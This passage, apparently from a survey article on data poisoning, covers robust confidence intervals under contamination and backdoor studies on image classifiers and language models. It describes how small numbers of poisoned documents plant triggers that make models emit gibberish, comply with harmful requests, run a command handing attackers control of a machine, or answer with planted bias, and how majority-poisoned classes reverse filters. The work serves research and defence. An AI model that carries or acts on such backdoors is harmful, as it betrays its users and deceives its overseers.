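1/√n + ε.

The median achieves this. For small ε and large n, a 95% interval extends 2.57 × (1.36/√n + ε) on either side of it, or about 0.06 for 10,000 samples and ε = 1%. When the defender knows only that ε is at most 5%, the shortest possible length is of order

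1/√log n + 1/√log(1/ε).

On clean data the second term disappears, but the first shrinks extremely slowly. Halving 1/√log n means raising n to the fourth power, from 10,000 to 10¹⁶, whereas halving 1/√n takes only four times as many samples. The defender gets this wide an interval even on clean data, because the interval has to remain valid if the data are poisoned.

Clean data with a mean of 0 can look like poisoned data with a slightly different mean. Suppose the true mean is 0.01 and the attacker controls 5% of the data. To make the mixture look like clean data centred on 0, the attacker needs poison with density 20φ(x) − 19φ(x − 0.01), where φ is the standard Gaussian density. This expression is negative, and so impossible as a density, only beyond x = 5.13, where about one in seven million clean samples falls. The attacker can leave out this part, and a defender with 10,000 samples has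 practically no chance of noticing.

Luo and Gao give an interval that achieves the optimal order without using ε, based on how far the extreme readings lie from the centre. But "optimal order" leaves out a constant factor, which is important here. For 10,000 clean samples and 95% confidence, their formula gives an interval about 1.2 standard deviations long. A defender who assumes the full 5% contamination can use an interval around the median that is less than 0.2 standard deviations long. Luo and Gao's interval becomes shorter than this only at sample sizes far beyond any real dataset, so their result is more useful as a limit on what is possible than as a method.

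### How the cost depends on the data

Not knowing ε widens the interval more when the clean data have heavier tails. The Laplace density, proportional to e^(−|x|), falls much more slowly than a Gaussian's. Luo and Gao show that an attacker with 5% of the data can then make the full dataset look exactly like clean data with a different centre. This works for any shift up to ln(20/19), or about 0.05, because the density the attacker needs is never negative in that range. A valid interval therefore has to extend at least 0.05 to each side of the true centre, even with unlimited clean data. When ε is known, Laplace data are no harder to handle than Gaussian data.

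For pass-or-fail records, how precisely the failure rate can be estimated depends on how many parts failed. With 10% failures, as in the factory example, an interval that allows for 10% contamination must include both 0 and 10%, however many records there are. But Cho and colleagues show that if all 1,000 parts passed, an interval from 0 to about 1.5% is valid at 95% confidence, assuming only that ε is below one half. If the true failure rate were much higher, the honest majority of the records would almost certainly include some failures.

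They also study networks in which an attacker controls all the links of a fraction ε of the nodes. An estimate of how often two nodes are linked can be just as accurate even if ε is unknown, but the confidence interval then cannot get shorter as contamination decreases.

Diakonikolas and colleagues later extended the Gaussian result to d dimensions, where the interval becomes a region. Its smallest possible diameter is of order 1/√log(n/d) + 1/√log(1/ε). One could construct such a region by computing an interval in every direction and keeping the points that lie within all of them, but this would take far too long. There is also evidence that no fast method exists. To reach a diameter of order 1/√m, an algorithm that uses the data only through estimated averages needs either exponentially many steps or a number of samples that grows like d to a power proportional to m. Halving the diameter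 therefore quadruples the exponent. Ignoring constants, this could raise the number of samples needed in 100 dimensions from 100⁴ to 100¹⁶.

The paper gives an algorithm that roughly matches this limit. It starts from a robust estimate of the mean and searches for weights on the samples that make their averages, variances and higher moments match those of a Gaussian centred at that estimate. Estimating the mean has no comparable limit, even when ε is unknown.

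### Contamination before measurement

A defender can get shorter confidence intervals by assuming a weaker attacker. In Efron's two-groups model, contamination affects which objects enter the study, but every object is then measured with the same kind of random error. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (Wang, Chai and Gao, 2026) gives the example of a sequencing experiment that includes a few cells of the wrong type, although the laboratory measures every cell properly. The outliers can have any true value, but the measurement error blurs them, so they cannot imitate clean data as precisely as arbitrary poison can.

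The table compares the lengths of the shortest possible intervals on clean data when the defender does not know the data are clean. It leaves out constants, and for Efron's model the lengths are in units of the measurement error's standard deviation.

| Setting | Order of the length | Samples needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary poison, Gaussian data | 1/√log n | n⁴ instead of n |
| Arbitrary poison, Laplace data | does not shrink | impossible beyond a fixed length |
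| Efron's model, size of measurement error known | n^(−1/4) | 16 times as many |
| Efron's model, size of measurement error unknown | n^(−1/8) at best | at least 256 times as many |

For 10,000 samples, n^(−1/4) is 0.1 and n^(−1/8) is 0.32, compared with 0.01 for 1/√n. The last row applies when the defender can assume that ε is below one third. If ε could be higher, the limit worsens to n^(−1/16), or 0.56 for the same sample size, and it worsens again if ε could exceed 7/15. Assuming only that poisoned data are a minority therefore gives a worse limit here than assuming a bound of, say, 30%.

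The defender has to choose between the two models before looking at the data. Wang and colleagues prove that an interval valid against arbitrary poison cannot also achieve the shorter lengths when the contamination follows Efron's model. For data poisoning, the choice depends on the stage at which the attacker can interfere. Efron's model could suit a company that takes its own measurements of objects from untrusted suppliers, but it does not suit a dataset of files from the web, where an attacker can write the final values directly.

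## Does a small poisoned fraction mean a small danger?

The harm a given ε can do determines how precisely a defender needs to know it. A small ε keeps the error in an estimated mean small, but it doesn't limit the harm from a backdoor in the same way. In 2025, researchers planted a backdoor in a language model with poison that made up 0.00016% of its training text.

### Average error and rare inputs

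Guarantees for classifiers usually limit the average error over all inputs. A model with an average error of 1% might get 1% of every kind of input wrong, or it might always get one kind wrong, if that kind makes up 1% of the total. A backdoor attacker wants the model to always fail on a far rarer kind of input, one that contains a trigger. If one input in a million contains the trigger, a backdoor that always works adds at most 0.0001 percentage points to the average error. A test on 10,000 random inputs has only a 1% chance of including the trigger.

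Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, found that backdoors barely changed the ordinary accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier. When trained on clean data, the classifier labeled 95.3% of test images correctly. When they added 50 poisoned images, or 0.1% of the dataset, it labeled 95.2% correctly but put every image with the trigger into the attacker's class. With five other attacks, ordinary accuracy stayed between 94.7% and 95.4%. *PoisonForge* (2026) found a similar result for language models fine-tuned with 1% poisoned data. In 36 comparisons on standard benchmarks, the scores of poisoned and original models differed by 1.0 percentage point on average, and the poisoned model scored slightly higher in 16.

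A little poison barely raises a model's average error because training brings the parameters close to the point where that error is lowest, and near that point a small step in any direction hardly changes it. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove that under smoothness conditions, a small poisoned fraction ε moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε but generally raises the average error only in proportion to ε². Cutting the poison from 1% to 0.1% would then reduce the average harm by a factor of 100. In the language models they trained, the harm grew roughly as a power of ε, but the exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. They suggest that heavy-tailed data, in which rare examples carry much of the information, could explain the difference. They measured only how well the models predicted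 clean text, so their curves don't apply to backdoors.

A model also needs spare capacity to learn a backdoor alongside its ordinary behaviour. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) proves that, in its formal setting, a backdoor attack is possible only if the family of models can memorise irrelevant inputs on top of a correct classifier. If it can memorise inputs with the trigger in this way, an attack exists. Large neural networks usually have plenty of spare capacity, which helps explain why the attacker doesn't have to sacrifice ordinary accuracy.

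### Damage to the average

A small share of poison can sometimes do a lot of damage to average accuracy too. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, trained a linear classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews on IMDB. They added poisoned reviews amounting to 3% of the 25,000 clean ones, so ε was 2.9%. The test error rose from 12% to 23%, even though the defender knew the true centre of each class, which no real defender does, and discarded any sample too far from it before training.

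The same defence kept the error to 4% or less on two sets of images, handwritten 1s and 7s and photos of dogs and fish, even when the poison amounted to 30% of the clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the difference to the review classifier's features, which were 89,527 distinct words, many of them irrelevant to whether a review was positive. These gave the attacker many ways to mislead the classifier without placing poison far from the centre of a class. The harm that 3% poison can do therefore depends heavily on the dataset.

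A more realistic defender has to calculate the centres from the poisoned data. With 30% poison, the attacker could shift the centres, and the error on the digits rose to 40%. With up to 5% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that the digits were safe. A follow-up, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), describes three attacks that raised the error on IMDB reviews and Enron emails despite a range of such defences.

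A developer with clean test data would at least notice an error of 23%, but the same test would not reveal a backdoor. Later experiments tested how little poisoned data a backdoor needs.

### A fixed number of documents

Earlier studies of poisoned language models usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. Anthropic calls this unrealistic because developers train larger models on more text, so the attacker would have to supply more poison. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens.

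Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage of poisoned data matters. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. For each of these eight combinations of model size and text amount, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training data. They trained each setup three times, for 72 runs in total.

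The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's text, or how unpredictable it is, with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack did not succeed.

| Model size | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed to keep the share at 0.0035% |
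|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |

Backdooring the largest model took no more poisoned documents than backdooring the smallest, and the backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training in every model. If success depended on the percentage of poisoned data, the largest model should have required about 5,400 poisoned documents.

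Part of the explanation may be that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the larger amount of clean text they are trained on. *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. Clean documents also do not contain the trigger, so training on them probably does little to make the model unlearn what follows it.

Souly and colleagues checked the result with a second backdoor, which switched a model's output from English to German. They resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples the model had trained on. The attack needed somewhat more poisoned samples when many were in the same batch, the group of samples that a model processes before each update. The researchers suspect that the model needs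 a certain number of successive updates that include poisoned samples to learn the backdoor.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a general language model into an assistant. Here the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples, and the number of clean examples had little effect on how many poisoned ones the attack needed. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Without the trigger, or with a similar phrase in its place, the Llama models still refused harmful requests, and their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

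These numbers give an idea of how much of the poison a filter has to catch. Since 100 documents were too few, catching 150 of the 250 might be enough to stop this attack. If the attacker placed 2,500, the filter would have to catch 96% of them. Placing that many takes effort, since *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that an attacker would have to target 100,000 to 1 million web pages to get even 250 documents into a training set. (Under the Lethal Dose Conjecture, the best possible defence could tolerate an amount of poison that grows with the dataset, but ordinary training includes no such defence.)

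Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and 250 poisoned documents may be too few to teach a more complicated one. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters. When Souly and colleagues took models with a backdoor that made them switch to German and continued training them on clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

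### A backdoor in an agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more complicated behaviour and whether it survived. They studied agents, which are language models that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a command that would give the attacker control of the user's machine.

They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then turned each model into an agent using only clean data, in three stages: imitating good examples, learning from human preferences, and practising tasks whose results were checked automatically. In one version of the attack, the poisoned documents showed conversations in which the agent ran the command. In the other, they described the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, as if it were a fact.

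In a test of the prose version, the trigger was a kind of file path that could occur naturally on the target's computers. The researchers sampled 32 responses to each request from the 4-billion-parameter agent, and for 92.7% of requests, at least one response contained the command. They counted this as a success because, they reason, an agent would meet the trigger many times in use and the attacker needs only one success. The command appeared in 50.9% of single responses, which is closer to the risk for a user who makes one such request.

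The way of counting matters even more for the other trigger, a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. With this trigger, the same model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 10.5% of requests, but in only 1.8% of single responses. If every request carried the same risk, roughly 40% of them should have produced the command at least once, so the successes were evidently concentrated on a few requests.

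The amount of poison alone was a poor predictor of whether the attack would work. At the same 0.1%, the prose version succeeded on 92.7% of requests with the file-path trigger, while the version with sample conversations succeeded on only 3.2%. The three clean training stages did not remove the backdoor, and ordinary benchmarks did not reveal it. After the first stage of training, poisoned models averaged 58.5% on these benchmarks and the clean model scored 58.3%.

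Hu and colleagues' three models had the same amount of clean text and the same amount of poison. With the file-path trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%, which appears to confirm that larger models are easier to poison. Because the amount of text was the same, this comparison doesn't test whether a fixed number of documents is enough as the dataset grows. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the poison consisted of about 500,000 short documents, 2,000 times as many as the 250 in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

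Hu and colleagues also ran smaller attacks in which the amount of clean text grew with model size, at about 25 tokens per parameter. The table shows the results for the rare-string trigger, again counting any of 32 responses.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

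With the file-path trigger, 250 documents had no effect on any of the three models. Document length doesn't explain the difference from the gibberish experiments, where documents were about 1,700 tokens long rather than about 200. Even 2,500 of the shorter documents, which together contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues used, had almost no effect. A more complicated behaviour that has to survive further training seems to need much more poison. Each figure in the table comes from a single run, and the results for the largest model fall as the poison increases, so the figures are too noisy to show whether the required number of documents stays constant.

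Hu and colleagues doubt that developers can guarantee clean training data. They recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, a defence that doesn't depend on ε.

### When clean data strengthen the poison

Diluting poisoned data with clean data does not reliably weaken an attack. In the gibberish experiments, dilution made little difference, and in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), it made some attacks much stronger.

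The main experiment used a model told to answer only in German. The researchers asked it to continue lists of numbers, in requests from a user called Michael, and kept 5,000 of its answers. The answers contained only numbers. They fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, Qwen3-8B, on these answers and then asked it ordinary questions. It never answered in German. When they added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users, without the instruction to use German, the copy answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time. It still answered everyone else in English. (A model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output doesn't show the trait, an effect called subliminal learning.)

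Adding the clean lists reduced the poisoned share from 100% to 4.8%. In another test, the researchers kept the dataset at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share. The rate of German answers was zero with no poison, peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and fell back to zero when all were poisoned.

Longer training doesn't explain the effect. The researchers also trained the model on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone, for as many steps as it took on the largest mixture, and it still gave no German answers. When trained on 20 times as many poisoned examples and no clean ones, it answered in German at most 4.0% of the time.

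Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in cases without subliminal learning. The table shows how often the trait appeared when the trigger was present.

| Trait | Poisoned examples without matching clean ones | With matching clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answers like someone from the 19th century, after learning outdated bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives harmful or hostile answers, after learning to cheat on small tasks | 6.7% | 15.7% |
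| Reads other handwritten digits as 7, after learning mislabelled digits with a white patch | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Every dataset in the second row had 970 examples, so the model trained on about 194 poisoned examples behaved worse than the one trained on 970 poisoned examples. The latter behaved hardly worse than a model with no fine-tuning (4.3%).

The researchers explain this with a simple regression model. Each poisoned example has two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael). The two always occur together, so it is impossible to tell from the poisoned data which one goes with the trait. The model favours small coefficients because, like ridge regression, it penalises their squares. If the task feature has size 10, because it covers the whole form of the request and answer, and the trigger feature has size 1, then predicting a trait of strength 1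 takes a coefficient of 0.1 on the task or 1 on the trigger. The squared penalties are 0.01 and 1, so the model relies almost entirely on the task feature. An ordinary question from Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so the trait does not appear.

Clean examples contain the task without the trait. They rule out the task as the explanation, which leaves the trigger. For n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

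L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here a and c measure how strongly the penalty holds back the task and trigger coefficients, respectively, and a is much smaller than c. q measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated tasks to 1 for identical ones. Clarke and colleagues use the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500. With these values and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises it to 76% if their tasks match the poisoned ones perfectly, but it stays at 3% if the tasks are unrelated.

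The formula reproduces the rise and fall at a fixed dataset size, but with q = 1 it puts the peak where about half the data are poisoned, rather than 30%. It also does not explain why very large amounts of poison sometimes work on their own. For example, a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean ones. The researchers present the account as a simplified hypothesis.

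Its main conditions do match the results of further tests. Removing the names from all the examples eliminated the German answers in all nine settings tested. The clean data also had to resemble the poison. Models gave no German answers when general instruction data replaced the clean number lists, and in the experiment on cheating, the rate of bad answers was 15.7% with closely matched clean data, 9.7% with general instructions and 6.0% with mathematics problems. The effect also required a minimum amount of poison, about 500 examples among 100,000 clean ones for Qwen3-8B. Adding still more clean data weakened the effect again once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example.

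Dilution does work against some attacks. Clarke and colleagues cite a study by Rando and Tramèr in which a backdoor planted through human preference data failed when less than about 5% of the data were poisoned. In their own experiments, Clarke and colleagues only fine-tuned two small language models and one small image classifier, so nobody yet knows whether clean data can strengthen poison in the same way when a large model is trained from scratch.

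Testing suspicious data separately can therefore miss poisoned data. A defender who trained a model on the 5,000 number lists alone would find nothing wrong with the model, and might then add the lists to a larger dataset of similar lists, where they create a backdoor.

### Why an attacker may prefer less poison

An attacker who can place more poison may still choose not to, because a stronger backdoor is often easier to find. Lukas and Kerschbaum studied this trade-off with a detector that examines the finished model. The detector repairs a copy of the model by training it further on a small set of trusted images. For each class, it then searches for a pattern that makes the original model, but not the repaired copy, assign images to that class. If it finds one that works well, the model probably has a backdoor.

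The table shows their results when the trigger is a small patch. The last column gives the chance that the detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one (guessing would give 0.5).

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of dataset | Attack success rate | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.01% | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% | 99% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 0.008% | 3% | 0.57 |
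| ImageNet | 4,000 | 0.3% | 93% | 0.96 |

On CIFAR-10, an attack with five poisoned images usually worked and was barely detectable. With 20 images, the attack worked almost every time but was much easier to detect. Adding more images after that did not make detection much easier, so using fewer images helps an attacker avoid detection mostly while the backdoor is still imperfect. On ImageNet, a successful attack was much easier to detect.

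Too little poison also puts the attacker at a disadvantage, because a weaker backdoor is easier to remove. On CIFAR-10, Lukas and Kerschbaum could repair a model poisoned with 10 images while lowering its ordinary accuracy by about one percentage point, compared with nearly two points for a model poisoned with 2,000. Using trusted data equal to 1% of the training set, they reduced the success rate of all six standard attacks on CIFAR-10 to below 5%. An attack they designed to spread the trigger over several patterns still succeeded at least 35% of the time after the repair, but the detector found it easily.

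They found no data-poisoning attack that was both hard to detect and hard to remove. A defender who only looks for signs of a backdoor may therefore miss a small attack that a routine repair would remove. On ImageNet, the repair needed trusted data equal to 2.5% of the training set, or about 31,000 images.

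## What happens when poisoned samples are the majority?

Poisoned samples can make up a small share of a dataset but most of one class. To plant a backdoor, researchers usually pick samples at random from the whole dataset, add a trigger, and change every label to the same target class. All the poisoned samples then end up in that class, which matters for filters that examine one class at a time.

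### A majority within one class

Suppose a dataset has n samples in k equal classes, and an attacker alters a share r of them in this way. The target class now contains rn poisoned samples. It keeps (1 − r)n/k clean ones, because the attacker has also altered a share r of its own samples. Poison outnumbers clean data when rn > (1 − r)n/k, which simplifies to

r > 1/(k + 1).

The threshold is 9.1% for ten classes, about 1% for 100 and 0.1% for 1,000. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and 1.28 million images, so altering about 1,300 images is enough. The threshold is the same for an attacker who adds new samples, if r is the new samples' share of the enlarged dataset. It rises slightly, to 1/k, if the attacker alters only samples from other classes.

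In CIFAR-10, altering 1% of the 50,000 training images puts 500 poisoned images in the target class alongside 4,950 clean ones. At 5%, there are 2,500 poisoned and 4,750 clean images, and at 10%, there are 5,000 poisoned and 4,500 clean. The table gives the poisoned share of the target class at the five rates that Wu and colleagues use in BackdoorBench, for three of their datasets.

| Share of dataset altered | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) |
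|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 33.4% | 50.1% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 50.3% | 66.9% |
| 5% | 34.5% | 84.0% | 91.3% |
| 10% | 52.6% | 91.7% | 95.7% |

Poison is the majority of the target class in eight of these 15 cases, although it never exceeds 10% of the dataset. (The figures don't apply to attacks that leave labels unchanged, because those can only alter images already in the target class.)

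The number of classes can therefore affect how well a defence does in a test. At a poisoning rate of 5%, Wu and colleagues found that most defences did much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on smaller datasets, and they recommend more testing on large ones. A poisoned majority in the target class may contribute to this result but cannot fully explain it. The poisoned share of that class was nearly as high in CIFAR-100, where the defences did much better, and many of the defences do not compare groups within a class.

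### Why the filters reverse

Tran and colleagues' spectral signatures filter gives high scores to the smaller of the two groups in a class, clean or poisoned, because it lies farther from the class average. Once the poisoned share of the class, ε, exceeds one half, the clean group is smaller, so the filter removes clean samples. The clean group's squared distance from the average is then (ε/(1 − ε))² times the poisoned group's, or about 28 times in CIFAR-100 with 5% of the data altered.

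The filter still finds the right direction, because the separation between the groups adds as much variance at 84% poison as at 16%. But the lemma that justifies the filter when poison is the minority also guarantees that it fails here, because the lemma applies to any two groups with limited variance, whichever one an attacker created. If poison is the majority and the squared distance between the means is at least 6σ²/(1 − ε), some cut-off separates the groups almost completely, with the clean samples beyond it.

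Suppose a defender removes the highest-scoring 15% of each class in this CIFAR-100 example. The target class has 475 clean images and 2,500 poisoned ones, so the filter removes 446. If the scores separate the two groups perfectly, all 446 are clean, and the poisoned share of the class rises from 84% to 99%. A network trained on the remaining data would still learn the backdoor. It would probably also fail to recognise real images of the class, which the defender could notice by checking accuracy for each class.

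When poisoned samples make up just over half of a class, the result is less clear-cut. With 10% of CIFAR-10 altered, the clean group's squared distance is only 1.2 times that of the poisoned group, so the filter would probably remove some of each. Knowing the exact amount of poison doesn't help here, because under Tran and colleagues' rule the defender would remove 7,500 images from every class. The other nine classes have only 4,500 images each, so the filter would delete them entirely.

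The results of activation clustering change more abruptly. If a defender removes the smaller of two well-separated clusters, the filter removes nearly all the poison when poison makes up 49% of the class, but nearly all the clean data when poison makes up 51%. A defender who instead removes any cluster below a fixed size, such as 35% of the class, would remove the clean 16% in the CIFAR-100 example.

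Chen and colleagues' third rule, which tests a cluster with a network trained without it, could also fail, even though it does not compare sizes. If the defender leaves out the clean cluster, the new network is trained on hardly any genuine members of the class. It would probably misclassify the ones left out, so the clean cluster would look poisoned too.

A poisoned majority in one class does not reverse every filter. Jin and colleagues' method counts votes across the whole dataset, so its assumption fails only when at least half of all samples are poisoned.

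### Picking out clean samples

Some defences start from a small set of clean samples. A defender without a trusted source has to find these in the untrusted data, and a few poisoned samples among them can make the defence fail. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested a method that uses 1,000 images to repair a backdoored traffic-sign classifier. The repair reduced the attack success rate from 97% to 13% when all the images were clean, but only to 82% when eight were poisoned.

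They then used five existing methods to pick 1,000 images from poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, 100 from each class. They tested twelve attacks, first with 10% to 33% of one class or 20% of the whole dataset poisoned, and then with about 40%. At both levels, only one of the 60 combinations of method and attack gave a set without any poison. (Several of the published scores at 40% are higher than their scale allows, so only the broad pattern is reliable.)

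One of the five methods picks the images closest to the class average. With a poisoned share of 40%, it mostly did worse than before, even relative to random choice. This fits the geometry above, since the average moves away from the clean group as the poisoned share grows.

Zeng and colleagues report a similar decline for picking the images with the lowest spectral scores, but their figures show that this method improved relative to random choice against nine of the twelve attacks. That doesn't make it safe, because random choice picks more poison as the poisoned share of the class grows. If a method picks half as much poison as random choice, 5% of the images it picks will be poisoned when the class is 10% poison, and 20% when the class is 40% poison.

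Zeng and colleagues' method, Meta-Sift, searches for a split of the dataset where a model trained on one part makes large errors on the other. A model trained on clean images does badly on poisoned ones, but the reverse is also true, so the split alone does not show which part is clean. They therefore assume that less than half of each class is poisoned. They start with every sample in the training part and stop the search early, so that this part remains the larger one. They then pick the samples that most clearly belong to it.

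At 40% poison, Meta-Sift picked no poisoned images under any of the twelve attacks. At 50%, it failed against all of them, picking 24% to 63% as many poisoned images as random choice would. As a result, 12% to 32% of the images it took from the affected classes were poisoned. For attacks on a single class, that is about 18 to 32 of the 1,000 images, well above the eight that ruined the traffic-sign repair.

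Meta-Sift did best against random mislabelling, probably because the wrong labels are spread over nine other classes. Even when half of all labels are wrong, a photo of a cat is nine times as likely to have the label "cat" as any particular wrong label. The right label can therefore be the most common even when most labels are wrong.

Zeng and colleagues consider a poisoned majority impractical. They give the example of CLIP, an image model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, for which an attacker would have to alter 200 million pairs. But they assume that poisoned samples are a minority within each class, and an attacker can make them a majority in one class by poisoning far less than half of the dataset.

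### Small groups within the data

Poison can also be the majority in a group that has no label of its own. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who wants a classifier to fail on one kind of ordinary input, such as photos of people in one age group, and to work normally otherwise. The attacker collects other examples of that kind, gives them a wrong label and adds them to the training data, with no need for a trigger.

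The researchers added 0.5, 1 or 2 times as many poisoned samples as the group had clean ones, so poison made up 33%, 50% or 67% of the group. For the results below, they formed the groups by dividing each dataset into 100 clusters of similar examples. The table gives the average rise in error, in percentage points, for the five groups that the attack harmed most.

| Task | 33% of group poisoned | 50% | 67% |
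|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photos, small network | 16.3 | 32.7 | 48.0 |
| CIFAR-10 photos, large network | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 |
| Gender from photos of faces, large network | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 |
| Positive or negative film reviews, large network | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 |
| Income from census data, small network | 19.1 | 34.3 | 36.7 |

Nothing special happens when poisoned samples reach half of the group. In most of these tests, the attack did a lot of harm while they were still a minority, and it did almost no further harm to the large CIFAR-10 network once they became the majority. Film reviews were the only case where most of the harm came after the halfway point.

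The attacks also poisoned only a small share of the whole dataset. In the worst case, 126 poisoned images, or about 0.5% of the training data, raised the error on one CIFAR-10 group by 74 points. Across the attacks on the five worst-hit groups in that setting, the error on all other images rose by an average of only 1.3 points, so a test of overall accuracy would show little of the damage.

These figures describe the most vulnerable groups, and a typical group would be harmed less. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) finds that groups in the census data differ widely in vulnerability, even under stronger attacks. An attacker may still want to target a particular group. When Jagielski and colleagues chose groups by education, race and gender, one attack lowered the income classifier's accuracy for Black women with a high-school education from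 91.4% to 76.7%.

They also prove that some classifiers cannot resist such attacks. Suppose the data consist of k separate groups, and the classifier chooses each group's label using only that group's samples. The smallest group has at most 1/k of the samples. An attacker who adds no more than that number of poisoned samples can have a better than even chance of changing the classifier's answers. With 1,000 groups, the attacker needs poison equal to at most 0.1% of the clean data. Real classifiers also learn from similar groups, which may be why no group's accuracy fell to zero even with twice as much poison as clean data.

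A defence can strengthen an attack when most of the samples in a group are poisoned. Jagielski and colleagues demonstrated this with three groups of 20 points, adding 30 poisoned points to one of them. Poison made up a third of the dataset but 60% of that group. They then applied TRIM, which repeatedly removes the samples that the model fits worst, and gave it the exact number of poisoned points. The model had already learned the wrong label for the group, so the group's genuine points had the largest errors. TRIM removed those points, which strengthened the attack.

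On real data, the results were mixed. For one group of faces with 67% poison, the attack raised the error by 48 points without a defence, by 17 with Sever, and not at all with TRIM. For another group with the same share, it raised the error by 24 points without a defence and by 26 with TRIM. A poisoned majority in a group doesn't always make TRIM counterproductive, probably because the model also learns from similar faces outside the group.

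Backdoor filters did little better. In the film reviews, spectral signatures removed 15% of the training data but only 13.3% of the poison, slightly less than expected from random removal. In one test on faces, activation clustering found all the poison but also discarded so much clean data that error still rose by 19 points, compared with 22 without the filter.

The same arithmetic applies to text about rare topics. If 200 web pages in a training set discuss a small company and an attacker publishes 300 more, the attacker has written 60% of the pages about that company, however many other pages the training set contains. A backdoor trigger is the extreme case, because if no clean document contains the trigger phrase, the attacker has written all of the text that does. A false claim about a real company appears alongside genuine pages, so planting it might take more documents than planting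 a trigger that appears nowhere else. But the claim could affect anyone who asks about the company, and the attacker wouldn't need to place a trigger in the question.

### When the attacker owns the dataset

Some attackers can poison as much of the data as they like because they train the model themselves. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who fine-tunes a language model to give biased answers on a subject and then publishes it for others to use. Users receive the model without its training data, so they cannot filter out the poisoned samples.

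The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta, to be positive or negative about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. Poisoned examples made up 5%, 33%, 50% or 100% of the fine-tuning data. Another language model rated the answers from 0 (no negativity) to 1 (extremely negative), and the original model scored 0.13.

Attempts to make the model more positive barely worked, with a best score of 0.10, partly because the model was already quite positive. The table shows the results of trying to make it more negative, averaged over the three subjects. Three of the methods are activated by the subject itself, and the other two by trigger words in a question about it.

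| Method | 5% poisoned | 33% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI: imitate biased answers by GPT-4 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| SFT: imitate the model's own biased answers | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| DPO: learn to prefer biased answers to ordinary ones | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| CBA: combination of trigger words | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| EmbedX: altered internal representation of trigger words | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

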